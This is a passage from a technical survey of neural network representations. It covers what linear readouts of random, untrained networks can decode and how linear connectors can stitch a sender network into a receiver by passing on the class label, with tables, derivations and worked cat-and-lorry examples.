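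which predicts 73.2% for the random-patch classifier. A trained network with the same original accuracy would be expected to lose about as much.

Linear readouts of random features reproduce some of the relations between classes found in trained networks. Amid and colleagues compared the weight vectors that CIFAR-10 readouts learn for the ten classes. For several classes, including "horse", the class with the most similar weight vector was the same in a readout of random features as in the output layer of a trained ResNet-18. Finding the same class similarities in two networks is therefore weak evidence that they have learned the same features.

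### Text

Sentence encoders usually take word vectors that an earlier model learned from large amounts of text. In *No Training Required*, Wieting and Kiela (2019) fed these vectors to random encoders and trained only a linear classifier on the outputs. Their simplest encoder multiplies each word vector by a random matrix and pools the results, for example by taking the maximum in each coordinate. Another, an echo state network, processes the words in order through random recurrent connections.

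The table compares these encoders with two trained ones. InferSent learned from labelled pairs of sentences, and SkipThought trained for about a month to predict neighbouring sentences. The last task is to detect whether a sentence has two adjacent words swapped, where guessing gives 50% accuracy.

| Encoder | Dimensions | Sentiment | Question type | Swapped words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled word vectors | 300 | 80.0% | 81.5% | 50.0% |
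| Random projection | 4,096 | 81.8% | 88.8% | 49.8% |
| Echo state network | 4,096 | 83.0% | 87.9% | 62.9% |
| InferSent (trained) | 4,096 | 83.5% | 90.8% | 57.3% |
| SkipThought (trained) | 4,800 | 82.9% | 88.4% | 69.4% |

Over ten tasks, the best random encoder averaged 1.7 points below InferSent and 0.4 points above SkipThought, though SkipThought was at a disadvantage because it used older word vectors. The word vectors account for most of the random encoder's performance. A sentence's sentiment depends largely on which words it contains, and a random projection preserves that information well. On a task that required identifying which of 1,000 words a sentence contained, the random projection scored 97.1% and SkipThought scored 79.9%.

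Word order is harder to recover. Pooling discards it, so the random projection does no better than chance at detecting swapped words. The echo state network recovers some of it because its connections process the words in sequence, even though they are untrained. The advantage of training was clearest on tasks of this kind.

*Calibrated concept profiles* (2026) finds a wider gap between trained and untrained accuracy in a language model. It reports linear probes for 164 distinctions on the model's residual stream, the vector that each layer updates and passes on. Before the model was trained, the median accuracy was 65.3%, compared with 50% for shuffled labels. At the first trained checkpoint, it was 99.8%. The untrained median was higher, at 80.2%, for a set of 31 distinctions read from hidden units. No distinction in either set reached 99% before training.

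The information readable from an untrained network may come entirely from its input. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) searched for features in small groups of coordinates in three language models and in randomly initialised copies of them. The copies scored between 0.60 and 0.68, where 0.5 is chance, and the trained models scored between 0.76 and 0.84. The paper attributes the copies' scores to random projection preserving similarities between input embeddings. No feature in the random Qwen and Gemma models met the threshold for discovery.

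The random networks in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) kept the trained word embeddings and had random weights only in the transformer blocks above them. Linear readouts of spatial information got worse through the random blocks, explaining about 38% of the variance at the last layer. The fully trained model ended about 25 standard deviations above the random networks. The paper recommends random networks of the same architecture as the baseline for any probe, because using guessing as the baseline means crediting the model with structure that was already in its input.

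When the input is informative enough, a readout from an untrained network can do almost as well as one from a trained network. *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025) compared a trained graph transformer, which processes molecules as networks of atoms, with an untrained copy on 32,054 molecules. The readout for drug-likeness scored 0.586 on the trained network and 0.581 on the untrained one. The untrained network scored within 0.036 of the trained one on every property tested, and slightly better on molecular size and weight.

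### Transformers with frozen random layers

In *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, Zhong and Andreas (2024) froze the intermediate layers of small transformers at their random starting values. They trained the embeddings, which turn input symbols and their positions into vectors, and the output layer, which turns the last vector into a prediction. In a separate test, they trained the output layer alone, which makes it a linear readout of a fully random network.

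The four tasks were modular addition (adding two numbers and taking the remainder after division by 199), finding the value that followed a given marker earlier in the sequence, adding two ten-digit numbers, and judging whether a string of parentheses is balanced. All the networks in the table have two layers and a width of 1,024.

| Task | Output layer only | Embeddings and output layer | Whole network |
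|---|---|---|---|
| Modular addition | 0.4% | 100% | 100% |
| Finding a marked value | 17.7% | 100% | 100% |
| Decimal addition | 27.3% | 100% | 100% |
| Balanced parentheses | 92.3% | 100% | 92.3% |

The two senses of "decodable" give very different results on modular addition. The linear readout gave the right answer for 47.9% of the training pairs but only 0.4% of new ones, which is no better than guessing among 199 answers. In random embeddings, the number 57 is no more similar to 58 than to 140, so the training pairs don't help the readout answer new ones.

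Training the embeddings changes this because it can find inputs that the network's random layers happen to process correctly. In modular addition, the learned embeddings arranged the numbers in a circle, as they do in fully trained networks. Ten directions out of 1,024 accounted for 73% of the variance in the embeddings, compared with 42% in a fully trained network. Zhong and Andreas conclude that embedding training steers the computation into a small subspace where the random network already performs the computation required for the task. The perfect scores in the middle column therefore do not show that a readout can extract the answer from arbitrary random features. *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers* (2026) similarly proves that a suitable prompt can make even a fully random transformer compute a kernel estimator, which predicts a value by averaging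 known values with weights that depend on similarity.

The method appears not to work for computations that need many dimensions at once. When Zhong and Andreas asked width-128 transformers to memorise arbitrary associations between numbers, the fully trained network got 80.5% right and the random one 4.5%. On simple children's stories, a random transformer of width 512 had a prediction loss of 2.64, against 1.35 for fully trained networks. A fully trained network of width 32 did about as well as the random one, with 0.7 million trainable parameters instead of roughly 10 million. Random transformers also imitated other small transformers poorly once the target's width rose from 12 to 16 and then 32.

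### What width and architecture contribute

Increasing width nearly always improves readout accuracy, with diminishing returns. Recht and colleagues gained only 0.9 points by raising the number of patch filters from 32,000 to 256,000, going from 83.3% to 84.2% without mirror images. Random sentence encoders generally improved between 512 and 24,576 dimensions, although Wieting and Kiela saw signs of overfitting on a few tasks. The echo state network's accuracy on question types rose from 87.9% at 4,096 dimensions to 92.2% at 24,576. The random transformers depended on width the most. Reducing their width from 1,024 to 16 lowered accuracy on modular addition from 100% to 1.3%, even with trained embeddings.

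Amid and colleagues included a linear random projection of the pixels as a control. As they drew more features, every nonlinear network improved steadily, but the linear projection's accuracy never rose above that of the raw pixels. This fits the kernel theory, since a linear layer's kernel is only as good as that of the raw input.

*Rethinking the Role of Spatial Mixing* (2025) reports the strongest effect of width, in networks that keep their spatial filters random and train only the weights that mix channels at each position. As these networks became very wide, their accuracy converged to that of fully trained ones. Such training does much more than fit a readout, because it adjusts the channel mixing throughout the network. But a 1×1 convolutional connector also mixes channels at each position, so this kind of operation can evidently make good use of random spatial filters.

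Convolution and pooling provide structure that doesn't depend on the weights. In the network of Saxe and colleagues, a pooling unit adds up the squared responses of one filter $f$ across an image region $x$. If the filter wraps around at the edges of an $n \times n$ region, the sum is

$$p(x) = \sum_{i,j} (f * x)_{ij}^2 = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_k |\hat f_k|^2\,|\hat x_k|^2,$$

where $\hat f_k$ and $\hat x_k$ are the strengths of spatial frequency $k$ in the filter and the image. Two useful properties follow for any filter:

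- Shifting the image changes only the phases of the $\hat x_k$, and the formula contains only their sizes, so the output stays the same.
- Among images of equal total strength, the output is largest for a pure wave at the filter's strongest frequency. A random filter almost always has one frequency that is stronger than the others, so the unit is selective for it.

A filter that does not wrap around has nearly the same properties, with an error that shrinks as the region grows. To measure how much convolution helped, Saxe and colleagues gave each position its own random filter instead of a shared one. Average accuracy fell by 3.8 points on NORB and 1.5 on CIFAR-10. Convolution helped, but by much less than the 25 points that separated raw pixels from the best random network on CIFAR-10. Most of that gain must come from operations the unshared networks also used, such as squaring and local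 pooling.

The exact distribution of the weights hardly matters. Saxe and colleagues got the same performance from uniform, Laplacian and Gaussian weights, as long as their mean was zero. *One-Bit Quantization for Random Features Models* (2025) proves that, for very wide networks and certain smooth activation functions, replacing every random weight with its sign leaves the test error unchanged. In tests on MNIST's handwritten digits, with ReLUs and 20 labelled examples per digit, the two versions had nearly the same accuracy. The activation function matters more. On CIFAR-10, Amid and colleagues consistently got their worst features from sigmoids.

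### Why untrained depth can hurt

Depth is the main exception to the rule that bigger random networks give better features. Amid and colleagues found that adding layers to a random fully connected network did not improve the readout. Random features from larger ResNets were worse than those from smaller ones, and a small network with two convolutional layers did best. Among the random transformers trained on stories, two-layer models beat four-layer ones.

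The reason is that each random layer changes how similar any two inputs are, and after many layers all pairs end up almost equally similar. Measure similarity by the correlation $c$, the cosine of the angle between two activation vectors. In a wide random layer, the new correlation depends only on the previous layer's lengths and correlation, not on the individual weights. *Deep Information Propagation* (2016) gives the general rule,

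$$q_{ab}' = \sigma_w^2\,\mathbb{E}\big[g(u_a)\,g(u_b)\big] + \sigma_b^2, \qquad c' = \frac{q_{ab}'}{\sqrt{q_{aa}'\,q_{bb}'}},$$

where $g$ is the activation function, $\sigma_w^2$ and $\sigma_b^2$ set the variances of the weights and biases, and $u_a$ and $u_b$ are normally distributed with the variances and correlation from the layer before.

For ReLUs without biases, the rule reduces to the arc-cosine kernel of the previous section, rescaled to equal 1 for identical inputs:

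$$c' = \frac{1}{\pi}\Big(\sqrt{1-c^2} + (\pi - \arccos c)\,c\Big).$$

Two inputs at right angles have $c = 0$, so after one layer their correlation is $1/\pi \approx 0.32$. It rises because ReLU outputs are never negative, and two lists of non-negative numbers generally have a positive dot product. Putting 0.32 back into the formula gives 0.49 after the second layer, and repeating this gives the correlation after each later layer.

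Units that output only the sign of their weighted sum have the opposite effect. If the angle between two inputs is $\theta$, a random hyperplane separates them with probability $\theta/\pi$, which gives

$$c' = 1 - \frac{2\theta}{\pi} = \frac{2}{\pi}\arcsin c.$$

For a pair with $c = 0.9$, the angle is about 26 degrees. About 14% of the units disagree, and the correlation falls to 0.71. The table follows several pairs through more layers:

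| Random layers | ReLU, unrelated inputs | ReLU, similar inputs | Sign, similar inputs | Sign, nearly identical inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| 1 | 0.32 | 0.91 | 0.71 | 0.91 |
| 2 | 0.49 | 0.92 | 0.51 | 0.73 |
| 5 | 0.74 | 0.94 | 0.14 | 0.23 |
| 10 | 0.87 | 0.96 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| 20 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The squared distance between two vectors of length 1 with cosine similarity $c$ is $2(1-c)$. Before the first ReLU layer, the unrelated inputs are ten times as far apart in squared distance as the similar ones. After 20 layers they are only about twice as far apart, and both distances have become small, so a readout needs larger weights to tell any inputs apart. With sign units, even nearly identical inputs give nearly orthogonal vectors after ten layers. In both cases, a new image of a cat is no longer much closer to the other cats than to the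 lorries, so the readout has little basis for generalising.

Which of the two happens depends on the slope of the correlation rule at $c = 1$,

$$\chi_1 = \sigma_w^2\,\mathbb{E}\big[g'(u)^2\big].$$

As *Les Houches Lectures on Deep Learning at Large & Infinite Width* (2023) explains, a slope below 1 gives an "ordered" network, in which all inputs converge exponentially fast. A slope above 1 gives a "chaotic" network, in which even close inputs separate and every pair approaches the same correlation, which is below 1. Strong biases favour order because every input receives the same ones, and strong weights favour chaos. At a slope of exactly 1, correlations change much more slowly. The ReLU network in the table has this slope because keeping its activations at a constant size requires $\sigma_w^2 = 2$ and the expected squared slope of a ReLU is one half. Networks of sign units are extremely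 chaotic because their slope is infinite.

A few random layers therefore do limited damage. *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos* (2016) reports that correlations typically take about 20 layers to approach their final value. Greater depth does not always cause the loss either. *Correlation flow governs learning at criticality* (2026) shows that the limiting correlation can still depend on the original inputs for suitable weight and bias variances.

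The scrambling also shows up when each layer's output is split into a linear copy of its input and a remainder that behaves like independent noise. *One-Bit Quantization* uses this approximation for activation functions with $g(-z) = -g(z)$. For inputs of unit variance, the linear part makes up about 93% of the output variance with the smooth $\tanh$, but only 64% with the sign function. After five layers of sign units, the linear part makes up only about 10%. A label that was a linear function of the input therefore becomes harder to read with every layer, and this happens faster with sharper nonlinearities.

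Skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output, carry some of the original similarities past each random layer. Amid and colleagues found that removing these connections from a random ResNet-18 made the readout worse. Removing batch normalisation, which rescales activations, made no difference to the untrained network.

### How many labelled examples it takes

Random and trained features also differ in how many labels a readout needs. The CIFAR-10 readouts of random features learned from up to 50,000 labelled images. *Weight-Space Programming Doesn't Need Transformers* (2026) reports that a classifier on DINOv2 features reached 95.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with only 100 labels, and 98.0% with all of them. Even the 100-label result is higher than the accuracy from 256,000 random patches with the whole training set. Eight small architectures trained directly on the pixels reached between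 21.5% and 32.9% with 100 labels. Images of the same class presumably form tight clusters in DINOv2's features.

Connectors can usually train on the full training set, so they have enough labels to decode the class even from features as inefficient as random ones.

On easy problems, accuracy may not distinguish random features from trained ones. *Linearly Separable Features in Shallow Nonlinear Networks* (2025) describes networks of width 128 on artificial data with two classes and low intrinsic dimension. A linear readout of the hidden layers was perfect at initialisation and throughout training, so its accuracy could not reveal any change in the features.

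Training on badly corrupted labels can even make the true labels harder to decode than they are in a random network. *On the Dynamics & Transferability of Latent Generalization during Memorization* (2026) compared simple classifiers on the hidden layers of random networks and of networks trained with partly corrupted labels. With little corruption, the classifiers always did better on the trained networks. With 80% of the labels corrupted, at least one of the two classifiers tested did better on the random network for fully connected networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and for AlexNet on Tiny ImageNet. This fits the failure of Bansal and colleagues' sender trained on entirely random labels, since memorising arbitrary labels can destroy similarities that a random network preserves.

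## How a linear connector turns a readable label into a working stitch

A linear readout turns the sender's activations into class scores, but the receiver's next layer takes an activation vector as input. A connector that works by passing on the label must read it from the sender's activations and write it as a vector that the receiver's upper layers classify correctly, and one matrix can do both.

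### The construction

Let $a$ be the sender's activation vector at the joint, with $d_1$ coordinates, and let $C$ be the number of classes. Write $e_c$ for the one-hot vector of class $c$, which has a 1 in position $c$ and 0 elsewhere. The connector is the product of two matrices:

- $W$, with $C$ rows and $d_1$ columns, is a least-squares readout with one-hot targets. For an input of class $c$, $Wa$ should be close to $e_c$.
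- $P$, with $d_2$ rows and $C$ columns, contains one receiver vector per class. Column $p_c$ can be any vector at the joint that the receiver classifies as $c$. The receiver's mean activation for images of class $c$ will do, if the receiver classifies that mean correctly.

Multiplying $P$ by $e_c$ picks out column $c$, so the connector $S = PW$ gives

$$Sa = p_c + P(Wa - e_c).$$

The receiver classifies $p_c$ correctly, and the other term, $P(Wa - e_c)$, is the readout's error mapped by $P$ into the receiver's space. Let $R_c$ be the region of that space that the receiver assigns to class $c$. The stitched network is right exactly when $p_c + P(Wa - e_c)$ lies in $R_c$.

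The construction requires a small enough error and one usable vector per class, but the two networks don't have to share any features. $W$ depends only on the sender and the labels, and $P$ depends only on the receiver, so two people, each with access to only one network, could compute them separately as long as they numbered the classes in the same order.

### Two classes by hand

Suppose the sender's activations are $(3,1)$ for a typical cat and $(1,2)$ for a typical lorry. The readout that gives $(1,0)$ for the cat and $(0,1)$ for the lorry is

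$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 0.4 & -0.2 \\ -0.2 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Suppose also that the receiver answers "cat" when the first coordinate at the joint is larger than the second, and "lorry" when it is smaller. Its own typical activations are $(4,0)$ for cats and $(1,3)$ for lorries. With these as the columns of $P$,

$$S = PW = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 1 \\ 0 & 3 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 0.4 & -0.2 \\ -0.2 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1.4 & -0.2 \\ -0.6 & 1.8 \end{pmatrix}.$$

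The table follows four inputs through the stitched network:

| Input | Sender's activation | Class scores | Connector's output | Receiver's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical cat | $(3,\ 1)$ | $(1,\ 0)$ | $(4,\ 0)$ | Cat |
| Typical lorry | $(1,\ 2)$ | $(0,\ 1)$ | $(1,\ 3)$ | Lorry |
| Unusual cat | $(2.5,\ 1.5)$ | $(0.7,\ 0.4)$ | $(3.2,\ 1.2)$ | Cat |
| Unusual lorry | $(1.8,\ 1.6)$ | $(0.4,\ 0.6)$ | $(2.2,\ 1.8)$ | Cat (wrong) |

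The readout scores the unusual lorry higher for "lorry" than for "cat", but the stitched network classifies it as a cat. The receiver's typical lorry lies closer to the class boundary than its typical cat does, so a blend of the two vectors tends to fall on the cat side. Replacing the lorry column $(1,3)$ with $(0,4)$ fixes this by sending the unusual lorry to $(1.6, 2.4)$, whether or not any real image produces $(0,4)$. Task-loss training can make this kind of adjustment because it changes the connector's outputs in whatever way improves the final answers.

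Now swap the columns of $P$. The connector becomes

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 4 \\ 3 & 0 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 0.4 & -0.2 \\ -0.2 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} -0.4 & 2.2 \\ 1.2 & -0.6 \end{pmatrix},$$

which sends the typical cat to $(1,3)$ and the typical lorry to $(4,0)$. The receiver calls the cat a lorry and the lorry a cat. The sender, the receiver and the readout are the same as before, and the new connector is no more complicated than the old one. With ten classes there are $10! = 3{,}628{,}800$ ways to order the columns, and each gives a connector that translates the sender's classes into a different set of answers. If stitching worked only by matching the sender's cat features to the receiver's cat features, such deliberately wrong stitches should fail. Smith and colleagues tried this with trained networks by shifting every label by one place.

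### How large an error the receiver tolerates

A least-squares readout with a bias, trained on one-hot targets, gives scores $s_1, \dots, s_C$ that always add up to 1. The connector outputs a weighted sum of the receiver vectors, $s_1p_1 + \dots + s_Cp_C$, in which some weights may be negative. If an input of class 1 gets scores of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, the correct class has the largest score, but the output is close to the average of all three receiver vectors, and the receiver might assign it to any class.

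A simple bound makes the tolerance more precise. Suppose that at $p_c$ the receiver's score for class $c$ exceeds every other score by at least $m$, and that none of these differences changes by more than $L$ per unit of distance at the joint. The answer is then right whenever

$$\|P(Wa - e_c)\| < \frac{m}{L}.$$

In the example, the receiver's score difference is the first coordinate minus the second, so $L = \sqrt2$. The tolerance is 2.83 around $(4,0)$ but only 1.41 around $(1,3)$. The unusual lorry lands 1.70 away from $(1,3)$ and ends up on the wrong side.

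$L$ can be large when many layers follow the joint, because each layer may magnify a difference. Mai and colleagues found signs of this in their vision models. Connectors that matched the receiver's activations at the joint to within an average distance of about $10^{-3}$ still produced much larger differences in the final features, especially after shallow joints. When they stitched DINOv2 into SigLIP2 at layer 2, task-loss training reached 33.1% accuracy if they started by matching activations at the joint, and 51.7% if they started by matching the final features. At layer 22, where only two layers followed, the accuracies were 70.3% and 71.8%, respectively.

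Conversely, a large distance at the joint can do no harm. Csiszárik and colleagues started task-loss training from the least-squares match to the receiver's activations. During training, the connector's outputs moved further from those activations while the stitched network's loss fell. Some movement away was inevitable, because the starting point already had the smallest possible squared distance. But the fall in the loss shows that closeness to the receiver's activations does not determine the stitched network's answer. Least squares does not account for where the receiver's decision boundaries lie.

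Being linearly decodable in the ordinary sense doesn't guarantee a small regression error. For example, a sender with one unit might output $-1$, 0 and 1 for three classes. A softmax readout can classify them correctly, but the least-squares readout gives the middle class a score of $\tfrac13$ for every input, and an input of that class gets three equal scores. Any affine connector sends the three outputs to evenly spaced points on a line, so it cannot match three receiver vectors that form a triangle. Training on the task loss might still find another line that passes through the receiver's three class regions in the right order. The construction is therefore sufficient for a stitch, but other connectors may work where it fails.

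### The joint before the final classifier

At the last joint of many image classifiers, only a linear classifier remains in the receiver. Let $V$ be its weight matrix, with one row per class. If the rows are linearly independent, the pseudoinverse of $V$ satisfies $VV^\dagger = I$. Choosing $P = V^\dagger$ gives

$$VSa = VV^\dagger Wa = Wa.$$

The stitched network's class scores equal the readout's scores, and a bias in the connector can cancel any bias in the classifier. The regression error no longer matters, because the network classifies an input correctly whenever the correct class has the largest score. $W$ can be any linear readout, including one that minimises the softmax loss.

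This works in the other direction too, because for any connector $S$, the product $VS$ is a linear readout of the sender. The lowest possible stitching penalty at this joint is therefore the error of the best linear readout of the sender minus the receiver's own error. Two receivers with the same accuracy but entirely different features would give the same penalty, so a low penalty here is evidence only that the label is readable.

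The columns of $V^\dagger$ may be unlike any real activation, but ordinary class means often serve as well. *Prevalence of Neural Collapse* describes what happens in the last layer when training continues for a long time, which makes the reason clear. *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training* (2020) reports that the activations of each class gather around their mean, and that the class means approach equal distances from the overall mean and equal angles to each other. The final classifier comes to choose the class with the nearest mean. Let $\bar p$ be the average of the class means, and let $m_c = p_c - \bar p$ have length $\rho$. For scores that add up to 1,

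$$m_c \cdot (Ps - \bar p) = \frac{\rho^2}{C-1}\,(Cs_c - 1).$$

This is largest for the class with the highest readout score, so that class always has the nearest mean. In a receiver with this geometry, the plain construction from class means gives the same answers as the readout.

### Rank and parameters

The rank of $PW$ is at most $C$, since everything passes through a list of $C$ scores. Between two layers with 512 channels, a linear connector has $512 \times 512 = 262{,}144$ weights. With ten classes, $P$ and $W$ together have 10,240 entries. Replacing $P$ with $PG$ and $W$ with $G^{-1}W$, for any invertible $10 \times 10$ matrix $G$, leaves the connector unchanged, so 100 of those entries are redundant. That leaves

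$$10 \times (512 + 512 - 10) = 10{,}140$$

degrees of freedom, about 4% of the number available. When the scores add up to 1, the linear part needs only rank nine.

The reduction in degrees of freedom is much smaller for ImageNet. A rank-1,000 connector between two layers of 2,048 channels has about 3.1 million, or 74% as many as a full matrix. Early layers of a ResNet-50 have fewer channels than ImageNet has classes, so no linear map can turn their channels into 1,000 independent scores.

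A connector can have a lower rank than the number of classes. For example, ten classes can be represented by points spaced 36 degrees apart around a circle, and a linear classifier with one weight vector pointing at each point can distinguish them all. Rank two is therefore enough in principle, although the margins between neighbouring classes are small and the receiver's upper layers must be able to separate points arranged this way.

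Csiszárik and colleagues tested low-rank connectors on Tiny-10, a ten-layer convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, whose layers have 16 to 64 channels. Each connector was a product of two thin matrices, like $PW$, but with an inner dimension of 4, 8 or 16 instead of the number of classes. They trained both matrices on the task loss. For comparison, they computed the best least-squares connector of the same rank, which keeps the directions that account for most of the variation in the matched activations.

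At a given rank, connectors trained on task loss were clearly more accurate than those fitted by least squares. Csiszárik and colleagues found much the same across the layers of Tiny-10 and on ResNet-20. The directions that matter for the class therefore differ at least partly from those in which the activations vary most. For example, a photograph's brightness could account for much of the variation without helping to distinguish a cat from a lorry.

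We would expect this result if stitching depends mainly on a few label directions. At a 64-channel joint, a rank-4 connector has 496 degrees of freedom, compared with 4,096 for a full matrix. But the experiment doesn't prove that a low-rank connector carries only the label, because two networks with a shared code might also share a few especially useful features. It is also weaker evidence about the 16-channel layers, where a rank-16 limit has no effect.

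A related experiment pushed as many of the connector's entries as possible towards zero. When about 80% to 90% of the entries were zero, the accuracy of direct matching fell drastically, while connectors trained on the task loss still worked. Reproducing the receiver's activations evidently requires more nonzero entries than performing the task does.

### One map at every position

A 1×1 convolution computes $Sa(u)$ from the channel vector $a(u)$ at each position $u$, so it cannot read the label from the whole grid at once. Connectors for transformers likewise apply one affine map to every token, as *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* describes. In an image model, a token is usually the vector for one patch. Bansal and colleagues added batch normalisation on both sides of the convolution to make training easier. After training, these steps only rescale and shift each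 channel by fixed amounts, so the whole connector is still a single affine map.

This makes no difference if the receiver simply averages each channel over the $n$ positions and then applies its linear classifier. Averaging and linear maps can change places:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_u Sa(u) = S\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_u a(u)\Big).$$

The connector then reads out the sender's channel averages, and the receiver does the pooling. The scores at each position don't need to be close to one-hot. For example, if a cat fills four of sixteen positions, a score of 4 in those positions and 0 elsewhere gives the required average of 1.

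With nonlinear layers between the joint and the pooling, averaging before those layers instead of after them can change the result. Scores of 3 and $-1$ at two positions average to 1, but if a ReLU comes first they become 3 and 0, which average to 1.5. The receiver also combines neighbouring positions, so it has to classify a whole grid of written vectors correctly. In a deep sender, each position's activations may depend on most of the image, so the connector could write nearly the same cat vector everywhere. An ordinary photograph would rarely produce such a uniform grid. The receiver vector for each class therefore has to lead to the right class when arranged in the patterns that a 1×1 convolution can produce, which is a stronger requirement than having some grid that leads to that class.

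### Early joints

Alain and Bengio showed with linear readouts that the label gets easier to read with depth, and it can be readable well before the end of a network. *The Tunnel Effect* (2023) reports that on CIFAR-10, linear readouts reach most of the final accuracy by about layer 5 of a 12-layer fully connected network and layer 8 of VGG-19, a 19-layer convolutional network. The later layers refine the representation but add little accuracy. In such networks, the construction could apply to more than half of the joints.

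This explanation does not apply to layers before the label becomes linearly readable. After the first residual block of a ResNet-18 adapted to CIFAR-10, each position's activations depend on a 7 × 7 patch of the 32 × 32 image. A patch this small might show part of a wheel or some fur, but it rarely shows enough to identify the class. The connector therefore has no label to read at each position, so the receiver's remaining layers, which Bansal and colleagues call "powerful nonlinear decoders", have to compute the class from the connector's output.

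The first convolutional layer shows how this can work without any learned agreement. Before the nonlinearity, the layer's activations at one position are linear functions of a 3 × 3 patch with three colours, which has 27 values. Write $F_s$ and $F_r$ for the sender's and receiver's matrices of filters, and $x$ for the patch. If the sender's filters span all 27 dimensions, then $F_s^\dagger F_s = I$, and the connector $S = F_rF_s^\dagger$ gives

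$$SF_sx = F_rx$$

for every possible patch. Sixty-four random filters satisfy this condition with probability one, so a random sender can supply the receiver's exact first-layer features. This is a real correspondence between the two layers, and it holds for every input. It exists because both layers respond to the same pixels, and training has nothing to do with it.

With fewer than 27 filters, the sender's first layer loses part of each patch. The ResNet-20 that Csiszárik and colleagues used has only 16 filters in its first layer, and stitching worked worst just after that layer, perhaps partly because of the lost dimensions. Stitching accuracy generally improved when they made the networks two, three or four times as wide, which gives the first layer more than 27 filters, but wider networks also differ in other ways.

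Random senders stop working when the joint is a little deeper. Bansal and colleagues found a high penalty for them, especially at late joints. Hernandez and colleagues got low accuracy from untrained senders almost everywhere, except at some joints near the start of both networks. They suggested that the connector could easily undo the sender's first few layers and give the receiver usable input. After more random layers, a linear map can no longer undo the sender, and the label is hard to read.

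Trained senders, by contrast, have low penalties at every joint. Decoding the label cannot explain this at joints where the label is not yet readable and random senders already do badly, so the trained layers must be supplying something useful that random layers do not. Shared learned features are a reasonable explanation, though the connector may still pass on only the features that help with the task.

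The amount of computation left in the receiver also explains why the direction of stitching matters. Hernandez and colleagues could stitch late sender layers into early receiver layers, but not early sender layers into late receiver layers. When the sender layer is late, the label is already readable, so the connector only needs to produce inputs that the receiver's many remaining layers turn into the right class. The reverse fails because the label is not yet readable in an early layer and a late receiver has too few layers left to compute it.

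However, a readable label is not always enough for stitching to work at an early joint. Smith and colleagues could not stitch clustered noise into the first two joints they tested in an ImageNet classifier, even though the noise classes were well separated. The difficulty must therefore lie in writing the label or in training the connector.

Different working connectors can also be blended at some joints and not at others. Csiszárik and colleagues trained connectors between the same two Tiny-10 networks from several random starting points, and kept those that achieved at least 80% of the receiver's accuracy. They then tested weighted averages of pairs,

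$$S_\lambda = \lambda S_1 + (1-\lambda)S_2, \qquad 0 \le \lambda \le 1.$$

The averages worked about as well as the originals at most layers, but often did not at the first three, even though both originals were accurate.

The shape of the receiver's regions could explain these results. When only a linear classifier follows the joint, each region $R_c$ is convex, so if $S_1a$ and $S_2a$ both lie in $R_c$, every point on the line between them does too, including $S_\lambda a$. When many nonlinear layers follow, the regions can have much more complicated shapes, and the average of two good inputs may be a bad one. The failures suggest that a usable input can be encoded in several separate ways at early joints, so one successful connector need not be the only translation between the networks.

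### Stitching loss as usable information

*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (Almudévar and Ortega, 2026) relates the stitching loss to information theory. Usable information is the information about a label $Y$ that a limited family of predictors $\mathcal V$ can extract from a representation $Z$. The quantity $H_{\mathcal V}(Y \mid Z)$ is the lowest cross-entropy that any predictor in $\mathcal V$ can achieve when predicting $Y$ from $Z$. Cross-entropy is the average of $-\log q$, where $q$ is the probability that the predictor assigns to the correct label.

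Let $Z_1$ be the sender's activations, $Z_2$ the receiver's own activations and $h$ the receiver's upper layers. The family $\mathcal V$ contains $h$, which takes $Z_2$ as input, and every stitched predictor $h \circ S$, which takes $Z_1$. Almudévar and Ortega proved that

$$I_{\mathcal V}(Z_2 \to Y \mid Z_1) = \max\Big(0,\ \inf_S \mathrm{CE}(h \circ S) - \mathrm{CE}(h)\Big),$$

where CE is the expected cross-entropy and $S$ ranges over the permitted connectors. The left side is the usable information about the label that the receiver's activations add to the sender's. If the receiver's cross-entropy is 0.20 and the best stitched network's is 0.26, the added information is 0.06. If the stitched network does better than the receiver, the added information is zero.

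With only $Z_1$ available, the lowest loss is that of the best stitched network. With both representations available, it is the smaller of the best stitched loss and the receiver's own loss, because each predictor in the family uses only one representation. Subtracting one lowest loss from the other proves the formula.

The result therefore depends on the family of connectors as much as on the two networks. Any connector of the form $PW$ in the family puts an upper limit on the added information. If such a connector's loss is no higher than the receiver's, the added information is zero, even if the networks share no features.

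The formula uses cross-entropy, while stitching penalties are usually measured by counting errors, and the two measures can give different results. Suppose the receiver in the cat and lorry example converts its score difference into a probability with the sigmoid function. The typical cat's difference of 4 gives a 98% probability of "cat", and the unusual cat's difference of 2 gives 88%. Both answers are right, but the cross-entropy rises from 0.02 to 0.13.

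Almudévar and Ortega also make a stronger claim about unrestricted connectors and a receiver whose upper layers make the best possible predictions. They state that a perfect stitch, with the same cross-entropy as the receiver, exists exactly when the sender's activations contain all the label information in the receiver's. If the sender's activations do contain it all, a stitch at least as good as the receiver exists. But such a stitch can also exist when they don't, as a version of the two bird classifiers shows.

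Suppose two species are equally common, and shape and plumage each indicate the right one 90% of the time, with independent errors. One network outputs the species that the shape suggests, and the other outputs the species that the plumage suggests. Each network's upper layers assign 90% probability to the suggested species. Stitching the shape network's output into the plumage network's upper layers leaves the expected loss unchanged, as does stitching in the other direction.

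Yet each network has information about the species that the other lacks. Shape alone leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty, while shape and plumage together leave 0.26 bits, so plumage adds 0.21 bits. The published proof wrongly infers from the sender's low uncertainty that the receiver's activations add nothing. The theorem about usable information still holds because its family contains no predictor that combines the two representations, so it correctly gives zero for the birds. A perfect stitch thus shows that two representations are equally useful to the receiver, but they may contain different information about the label.

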